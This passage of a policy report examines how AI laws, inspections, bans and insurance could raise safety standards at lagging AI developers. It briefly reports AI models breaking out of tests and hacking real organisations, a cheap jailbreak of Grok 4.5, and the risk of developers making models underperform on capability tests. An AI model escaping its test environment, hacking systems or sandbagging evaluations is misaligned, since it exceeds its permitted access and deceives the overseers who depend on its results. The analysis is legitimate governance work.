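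AI users could do the same. Say a laggard causes 25 harms per million requests and closes because it cannot meet a new minimum standard. If all its customers move to developers that cause one harm per million, harm falls by 96%. But if more than about 41% of them switch to an unregulated model that causes 60 per million, total harm rises.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law and sets no standard for how well a safeguard has to work. A large developer has to publish a safety framework that also covers models it uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

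Each company therefore largely sets its own minimum. Suppose one company writes in its framework that outsiders will test every new model, and another writes that it may consider outside tests. If both skip the tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A laggard can comply by promising little, and lawyers at a careful company have a reason to replace "will" with "may".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban came closer to setting a real minimum standard, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

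The EU's AI Act requires more. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, which specifies what a safety framework must contain. But the Code lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, and it would not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke for $58.

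Three proposals in Congress would go further by letting a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none is law.

### Which low-rated developers the laws cover

All three laws decide whom to cover largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. Basic rules on documentation and copyright apply to language models above 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and its duty to publish a framework applies only to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. New York's law, as amended, uses the same two tests.

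Outsiders can estimate training operations for a model whose developer publishes two numbers. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (the parameters the model uses at any one time) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

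a third of the EU's line and a thirtieth of California's. The same method gives the figures below for Z.ai and Alibaba. Epoch AI made the estimates for Mistral and xAI.

| Developer | Model | Estimated training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
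| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

By these figures, California's law covers one of the five lowest-rated developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the EU's stricter rules cover two. They are rough, because all five companies have released newer models and the figures for the last three leave out later stages of training. GLM-5 would need about 50% more compute to cross the EU's threshold, and its successors may have crossed it. California's threshold is about fifteen times GLM-5's total.

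These thresholds make sense if the main worry is losing control of the most capable system, since computing power is a rough guide to capability. They also spare small companies a lot of paperwork. But they are poorly suited to preventing misuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and was only months behind the leading models in ability. A developer that achieves similar abilities with less computing power can fall outside the law even if its model is the easiest to misuse.

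The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. A legislature could also base a threshold on test results, covering any model that completes, say, half the steps of a standard simulated cyberattack. Developers might then have a reason to make their models do badly on the test, so the regulator would have to run it.

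The thresholds closely match which companies have published frameworks. California's law very probably covers the five companies in the index that have a framework, and the other four appear to fall outside it. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The match and the timing are weak evidence that the law caused the difference, because all five had published some version before California's governor signed the law. Having a framework also did not prevent xAI's overall grade from falling to F.

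Chinese rules may also have slightly raised the scores of Chinese developers. The Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' leadership on safety. If so, law can raise the score of a company that does little voluntarily, though DeepSeek still received an F.

### Who signed the Code, and the case of Mistral

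The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with severe risks, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole Code included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

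Laggards generally signed at least one chapter. Cohere, last in Stelling and colleagues' ranking of frameworks, signed every chapter, and xAI signed the one that matters most for safety. Meta, which came fourth in the Institute's index, did not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

Mistral is the most awkward case for European law because it is based in Paris, signed the whole Code and still came last in the index. The Institute calls this "European dissonance" and recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework, improve its weak results on safety tests and take extreme risks more seriously.

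One possible explanation is that Mistral has a framework it hasn't published. The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, but does not always require them to publish the full text. Another is that the strict rules do not yet apply to Mistral's models. Mistral Large 2 was probably above the EU's computing threshold, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A later model might be below the threshold, because developers can make a model more capable without using more computing.

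Neither explanation accounts for the poor test results. But the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules. Mistral's grade shows that it was not enough for the duties to exist and for the company to sign up to them. The next edition will be a better test of enforcement if the Institute keeps Mistral on its list.

### What workplace inspections achieve

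California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, so researchers could measure their effect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but did not. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, though the interval was wide, at about 8% to 51%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

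This study is close to a randomised trial, but the researchers didn't have the original list from which the agency drew its random sample, according to the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They instead matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, but the department still rates the evidence of cause and effect as only moderate. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in high-injury industries.

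The same researchers then studied a national programme run by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, that targeted laggards. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes them as workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9%.

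One inspection prompts some repairs, and a 9% reduction in injuries is worth having, but a laggard remains far more dangerous than the average workplace. A workplace with three times the average injury rate would still have about 2.7 times the average after its inspection. To reach the average, it would need to cut its injuries by two-thirds.

### Choosing whom to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, so it matters which ones they choose. Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they put the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over ten years,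 worth nearly $1 billion.

Inspecting the most dangerous firm does not always prevent the most injuries. Suppose an inspection would cut injuries by 2% at a laggard that has 40 a year and by 10% at an ordinary firm that has 20. Inspecting the ordinary firm would prevent 2 injuries a year, compared with 0.8 at the laggard.

In practice this difference turned out to be small. Choosing the workplaces that would have the most injuries when the inspector arrived did nearly as well as choosing those that would respond best. Much of the waste in OSHA's approach came from relying on past injury rates. A firm with a terrible record may have fixed its machines since, or just had an unlucky year. This supports sending inspectors to the most dangerous firms, as long as the agency predicts danger from more than the firms' records. (Choosing by the number of injuries also tends to favour larger workplaces,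 so exposure is part of the calculation.)

A second problem with injury rates is that they rely on firms' own reports. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate leads inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that turn out to be fully compliant. This targeting also misses dangerous firms whose injury rates look low because they report inaccurately or because the hazards on their premises haven't yet hurt anyone badly.

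An AI regulator would have too few firms to train a prediction model on, but it could examine all of the dozen or so developers near the frontier every year instead of selecting 1% for inspection. It would then only need to decide how closely to examine each one. Independent attacks on models, such as FAR.AI's, would guide that decision better than the number of incidents a developer has admitted. A few surprise inspections of companies with clean records would help find those that hide their problems.

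Staffing is the harder limit. The unit responsible for the EU's new powers over advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on safety. The Federal Reserve had fifteen people supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone, and at that rate the EU's unit could supervise two companies.

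### When a firm fails

American banking law tries to stop supervisors from putting off unpleasant decisions. Under a 1991 law, a procedure called prompt corrective action ties what the regulator must do to how much capital a bank has. In simplified form:

| Bank's capital | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least 10% of its assets, weighted by risk | Normal supervision |
| 8% to 10% | Some limits, for example on certain kinds of deposit |
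| Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Below 6% | The regulator must add restrictions, such as making the bank raise capital or find a buyer |
| Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must normally close or take over the bank within 90 days |

Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that American banks raised their capital after Congress passed the law, including banks that had too little, and did not offset this by taking more risk. The law worked less well in the 2008 crisis. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the procedure for low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. The losses, as a share of assets, were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it. Capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad, so the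 law forced supervisors to act promptly on information that was already out of date.

An AI law could act on an earlier signal, such as an independent test that finds a low-effort universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The developer might then have 14 days to fix it. If the jailbreak still worked after that, the developer would have to switch off biology answers for most users, and after 60 days it would have to withdraw the model. The deadlines would bind the regulator as well as the company. No current AI law has anything like this.

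The EU deals with failure differently. Since 2006 the Commission has published a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or within the EU for safety reasons. Inspectors check foreign aircraft when they land at European airports, and the Commission uses their findings to help decide which airlines to list. It can also ban all of a country's airlines if the country's own authority supervises them badly, which is how most airlines get on the list.

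Indonesia is the best-known case. The EU banned all its airlines in July 2007 after several accidents, let the national airline Garuda and three others back in 2009, and lifted the last restrictions in 2018. Between 2014 and 2017, Indonesia's score in the UN aviation agency's safety audits rose from about 45% to about 80%. The ban probably helped, because the government wanted it lifted and had to satisfy European officials first. But the United States had also downgraded Indonesia, the country's airlines were growing fast and wanted foreign partners, and there is no way to observe how safety would have changed without the ban. Most of the improvement in the audit score came many years after the ban began.

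The AI Act gives the Commission some comparable powers. It can require a developer to reduce a risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of a year's revenue, so the fine can hurt a small laggard more than a large company.

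California has much weaker tools. Only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework there, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. SB 53 doesn't let the state order a developer to withdraw a model. A laggard could treat the fines as a business expense, though a public finding that it broke its own promises might cost it more in lost business and lawsuits.

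### Open-weight models from abroad

The airline ban works because aircraft have to land at airports, where European inspectors can examine them and an airline that ignores the ban will lose access. But anyone in Europe can download an open-weight model even if its developer has no office, employees or bank account there.

The AI Act formally applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if their model carries systemic risk. A Chinese developer of such a model must therefore carry out the same risk assessment as OpenAI.

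Enforcement is harder. A developer in Beijing could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, even if the Commission ordered it to. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it but may find no assets to seize. The Commission's strongest threat is to shut the company out of the European market, which matters only if the company earns money there.

The Commission could put more pressure on businesses within its reach by telling cloud companies and model-sharing platforms to stop offering the model in Europe, and by checking European companies that build it into products. This would deal with a lot of everyday accidents, because most people use AI through somebody's product, but it would do little about misuse. A person planning an attack can download a copy from a site outside Europe. They may also live outside Europe, and a pathogen released on another continent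 could still reach Paris.

Under the weakest-link rule, a law that covers every developer except one in another country may do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Raising the minimum standard at home can still delay misuse if the foreign model is several months behind. It also makes a later agreement easier, because a government can hardly ask others to enforce a minimum it does not enforce itself.

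The useful time to act is before a model is released. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release, which shows that foreign institutes can test a Chinese developer's model in time. But neither institute could order the developer to delay the release. Only the developer's own government could easily do that, and Indonesia's experience suggests that outside pressure works best when aimed at the home regulator.

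### Laggards or firms that disclose

The two companies with the best safety ratings may be the first to face formal investigation under the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins their models carried out during testing. The investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

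There are good reasons to investigate both companies. Their models hacked real organisations, they are among the most capable developers, and their exposure is enormous. They also were not fully open. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

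Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and a developer that kept no records would have had nothing to disclose. Other companies will see how the Commission responds. Suppose the Commission would discover a hidden incident 10% of the time. A company that cares only about fines will disclose an incident only if the fine for doing so is less than a tenth of the fine for concealing it. If the fine for concealment is the maximum of 3% of turnover, the fine for a disclosed incident would have to be below 0.3%. The Commission could also penalise missing test records directly, so that companies can't avoid penalties by not looking for incidents.

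It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption includes testing a model before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, points out that the Act is a product law built around putting things on the market, and sees no consensus on how it applies to a model still in testing. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the EU's first big case could fail for reasons unrelated to how careful the companies were.

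The Commission has questioned other companies as well as leading developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. A separate batch about copyright went to more than 30 companies, which are in the United States, Europe and Asia according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

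Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that those copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request gets another, and then risks a fine for not answering.

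This worked because anyone can see that a summary is missing. Safety frameworks are harder to check from outside, because under the Code companies send them to the AI Office and can keep much of the text private. If every developer above the threshold had to publish its framework and the date of its last outside test, it would be easy to see which companies had nothing to publish. A laggard could still publish something worthless, but an inspector would at least know where to start.

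Some information can also reach the AI Office without the developer's help. Mätzler notes that the Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), businesses that build on a developer's model can report the developer for breaking the rules. A business whose product keeps failing because of someone else's model has good reason to complain. The channel will be less useful against misuse, because customers of a model that refuses no requests may be happy with it.

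The remaining difficulty is that enforcement is slow. In July OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face, and by early December the Commission had not opened a formal case. By then OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can always say it has fixed the problem or shut down the model. Pandit suggests that regulators consider measures that also apply to the next model, such as cutting off internet access during tests until the company has solved its safety problems.

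## Raising the floor through insurers

An insurer can put pressure on a careless company sooner than the Commission can, because it doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule. Most business policies last a year, and an insurer that considers a company too risky can raise the price or refuse to renew when the policy ends. The insurer also loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. Some legal scholars therefore think insurers could do part of a regulator's work.

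### How an insurer could improve a weak firm

Suppose the careless company, with a 5% chance of a severe failure each year, and its nine competitors, each with a 0.2% chance, all apply to the same insurer. A failure would cost $20 million in damages.

The insurer first has to find out which company is careless. It can send a questionnaire, ask for records of past incidents, or pay someone to attack the companies' models. It can then refuse to cover the careless one. This would hurt, because large businesses often won't buy from an uninsured supplier. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want such customers. (Trout works for a company that insures AI products.)

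If the insurer accepts the careless company, it can charge more. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $40,000 a year for a careful company and $1 million for the careless one. A safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and brings the careless company up to the usual standard would save it $960,000 in premiums. The company would have the same average loss without insurance, but its managers might ignore a loss that probably won't happen this year, whereas the premium is due every year.

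The insurer can also require particular controls, such as releasing updates in stages, and refuse to pay if the company has dropped them. It can inspect its clients, as the American insurer Hartford Steam Boiler has done since 1866 by sending engineers to examine the boilers it covers. It can learn from each claim what went wrong at one client and warn the others. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results.

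Insurance also gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, because the company no longer pays for them itself. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the client pay the first part of every loss. Safety improves overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates.

### Why a laggard may escape

A laggard can go without insurance. Suppose the insurer can't tell the ten companies apart and charges each the average, $136,000. The careful companies are paying more than three times their fair price, so they leave first, like the best sellers in Leland's argument, and the premium rises towards $1 million for whoever remains. This is a form of adverse selection, in which what firms know about their own risk leads the riskiest to join a scheme or stay out of it. If the insurer can tell the companies apart, it quotes the laggard $1 million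 at the start, and the laggard may be the one to leave. In both cases the company that most needs supervision can end up with none, unless its customers or the law require insurance.

A laggard that does want cover can shop around. If one insurer demands outside testing of every model and another asks for a two-page form, the laggard will choose the form. The stricter insurer then loses business and may drop its demand.

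A deeper problem with the largest disasters is that they can cause far more harm than a firm could pay for. A firm with $1 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. A safeguard that costs $60 million a year and halves the risk would spare the public $250 million a year in expected harm but save the firm at most $5 million. The firm therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, or to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay.

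Compulsory insurance changes the sum, provided that the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium:

| Cover the firm must buy | Yearly premium, at cost | Firm's yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $30 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $105 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million |

(In the middle two rows the saving includes $5 million from the firm's own assets, which it would still lose in a disaster larger than its cover.)

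The $60 million safeguard is worth buying only in the last two rows. A law that required $5 billion of cover would make the firm pay a premium without giving it enough reason to become safer. The firm may be unable to buy the cover in the bottom row, because Trout estimates that companies can buy at most roughly $20 billion of cover commercially.

This assumes the insurer knows the risk is 1%. Car insurers can estimate risk from thousands of crashes a year, but there has never been a $50 billion AI disaster. If ten developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing one, there would be a 37% chance of ten years without any. If the true figure were 0.5%, the chance would be 61%. An insurer could therefore learn little from a quiet decade about which figure was right, although the higher one justifies twice the premium. EconoFact cites the lack of reliable incident data as one reason insurers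 doubt they can cover large AI losses.

### The argument over insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that good regulation depends on information, and that insurers are often better than governments at collecting and using it. An insurer already has to estimate how likely a harm is, decide which precautions are worth their cost, and investigate accidents. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. They describe areas where private insurers already regulate more than the state does.

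Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this hope is misleading. They accept that insurers try to counteract moral hazard, but think that beyond this, insurers do much less than Ben-Shahar and Logue suppose. According to Trout's summary, their examples include insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

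The last of these weakens an insurer's ability to learn from claims. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers who manage the response to a cyberattack often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victim's opponents might obtain the report in court. Insurers commonly pay for those lawyers. If AI insurers did the same, they could leave the industry with fewer records of its accidents than it has now.

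Both sides agree that insurers sometimes make their clients safer, but they disagree about how often. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people who are not the firm's customers, since neither customers nor a short-sighted manager will push the firm to prevent them. Data on these accidents is also the scarcest. For laggards, Abraham and Schwarcz seem closer to the truth as long as cover is voluntary, because an insurer has no power over a firm that doesn't apply for it.

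### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a good test, because people had been predicting since at least 2001 that it would reward secure companies. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore compared those predictions with the evidence up to about 2019, including their own interviews with nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) at Lloyd's of London.

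Cyber insurance was poor at raising security standards. In one study, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators did not take security into account. Application forms contained few questions about technology, and large clients often had a meeting instead of filling one in. Discounts were small compared with the cost of most security measures, so they mainly rewarded companies that would have had the measures anyway. Contracts rarely required clients to maintain their security. One insurer did refuse to pay a hospital group that had left systems unpatched and on default settings, but the common reaction was that the group should have negotiated that condition out of its policy.

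Woods and Moore blamed competition for much of this. Brokers steered clients towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. Payment card companies had avoided this problem by agreeing on one security standard for every shop that takes cards, but insurers that did the same would probably break competition law. Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". They thought that ransomware might change this, since one attack can lead to many claims at once, but warned that earlier signs of change had come to nothing.

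Ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. By the last quarter of 2021, American cyber insurance prices had risen 130% in a year, according to the broker Marsh. Insurers also began to require two-factor login, software that detects intruders on individual computers, and backups that an attacker can't reach, and they turned away applicants that lacked them. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods writes that ransomware ended the old pattern, in which buyers looked for the laxest underwriter and better-informed insurers could not use what they knew.

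Security probably improved at firms that wanted to stay insured, but it is hard to say by how much. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% in late 2024. Better backups are a likely reason, but everyone also grew more afraid of ransomware in those years, and victims learned not to trust the gangs' promises.

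Firms had not made all the improvements they reported on insurance forms. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an American electronics company that had reported using two-factor login. Travelers had checked this only after a ransomware attack on the company, and found that it used two-factor login only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

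Prices have also fallen since 2023 as more insurers entered the market, so buyers can again look for easier terms. If insurers keep their demands through several years of low prices, Woods will have been right about a turning point.

The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. A certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, so if the scheme caused that difference, it would be unusually good value compared with other safety regulation.

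The scheme is almost certainly responsible for only part of the difference in claims, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones 10%. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, then 1.9% of certified firms and 8.2% of uncertified firms will claim, making certified firms 77% less likely to do so. Gandal and colleagues, who tried to correct for this kind of difference in Israel, found that basic precautions cut the risk by only about half, even for the most exposed firms. An insurer could measure the scheme's effect by paying for certification at randomly chosen clients and comparing their claims with those of its other clients.

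### AI cover at the end of 2026

Insurers have responded to AI mostly by excluding it from cover. Until recently, few policies mentioned AI, and Trout reported in December 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far. Courts usually side with the client when the wording is unclear, so an insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI may have to pay for AI losses. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace the lost cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found these exclusions spreading through both general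 and professional liability policies in November.

The exclusions are far from universal. A think tank's survey of the market in September found that most insurers' policy wording still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

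A blanket exclusion gives businesses no financial reason to choose a safer model, because those using a well-guarded model lose their cover along with those using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build a proper market for AI insurance. In the meantime, exclusions may do some good if businesses that have lost their cover start asking their AI suppliers harder questions.

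A few specialists have moved in the other direction. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a policy backed by Lloyd's underwriters that pays when an AI system works much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has written a safety standard called AIUC-1. It arranges audits of AI agents against the standard and insurance for the agents that pass.

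Tying cover to an audit avoids the problem Travelers had, because an auditor checks the answers before an accident happens. But most companies that apply are trying to reassure business customers, and a laggard can ignore the arrangement. The amounts of cover are also small, generally tens of millions of dollars at most.

Frontier developers need far more cover. By 2025 OpenAI had arranged insurance for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor put the amount at up to $300 million, though sources disputed the figure. A payout of $300 million would pay for 0.6% of the $50 billion disaster in the example. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also promised some other parties compensation with no upper limit.

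When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (summarised in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Trout reaches a similar conclusion. Ordinary policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so many of the worst cases would not be covered.

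None of the three main AI laws, in California, New York and the EU, requires frontier developers to carry insurance. Customers may require it in their contracts, but a developer that gives its model away has no such customers.

American politicians have been more interested in liability, which determines how much there is to insure. The Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Such laws would give a rich company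 more reason to buy insurance and follow the insurer's advice. But the firm with $1 billion in assets would still expect to lose no more than $10 million a year, however strict the law.

### Compulsory cover

The best evidence that compulsory cover can raise the floor comes from Texas oil and gas. Small producers there sometimes polluted the land and then went bankrupt, leaving the state to clean up. Texas began requiring each producer to obtain a financial guarantee, usually a bond that a private company priced according to risk. The economist Judson Boomhower (2019) found that about 6% of producers left the industry at once, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining firms cut production by about 4% on average, the largest firms carried on as before, and pollution fell sharply.

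This is close to what a government would want from a policy aimed at laggards. Part of the improvement came from closures rather than better practice, but the closures were concentrated among the firms most likely to cause damage. It is less clear that the result would carry over to AI, because bond companies in Texas could judge risk using a long record of spills and abandoned wells from thousands of producers.

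Trout proposes a narrow mandate for AI that would cover only catastrophes and leave everyday accidents to the ordinary market. It would also encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its clients. With only one insurer, a laggard couldn't shop around for easier terms. Trout would forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurer wholly owned by the company it covers, because the company would then set its own terms. A broad mandate that let each developer buy a cheap policy anywhere would repeat the early history of cyber insurance.

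Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion judgment, so bankruptcy is not the main concern with them. Trout supports insuring them for other reasons, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to leave safety research to others. Trout expects insurers to correct the bankruptcy problem reliably among smaller frontier developers, which include several of the lowest-rated developers, such as Mistral and Z.ai.

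### The nuclear precedent

The United States has run a shared pool for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, whoever was at fault. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

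The private insurers inspect plants and charge more for those with worse safety records. The second layer of coverage gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Operators also review one another's plants.

A similar pool could give AI developers a strong financial reason to improve safety at their weakest competitor. Suppose that twelve developers each agree to pay $1 billion after any member's disaster, and that the annual chance of a disaster is 5% at the laggard and 0.2% at each of the others. The laggard's risk then costs every other member an expected $50 million a year. Cutting that risk to 0.2% would save the other eleven a total of $528 million a year, so they could pay for its safeguards and still gain financially.

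The laggard would have less reason to improve than this suggests, because it causes an expected $600 million a year in payments but bears only $50 million. The other eleven companies pay the rest. The pool would therefore need the power to charge the laggard more, inspect it and, as a last resort, expel it. Expulsion works only if developers are barred from operating without insurance, and members would be tempted to use it against a competitor that was taking their customers.

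It's hard to tell from the nuclear record how much of this works, because American plants have also had government licences and resident inspectors, and nobody can separate their effect from that of insurance. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, 22 years after the Act passed. The pool would also cover only a small part of the worst case. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times what the American pool could pay. Critics see the limit on liability as a subsidy, since operators don't pay premiums for damage above it. Trout has suggested that for AI the government could insure the losses that private insurers can't cover and charge each developer according to its risk.

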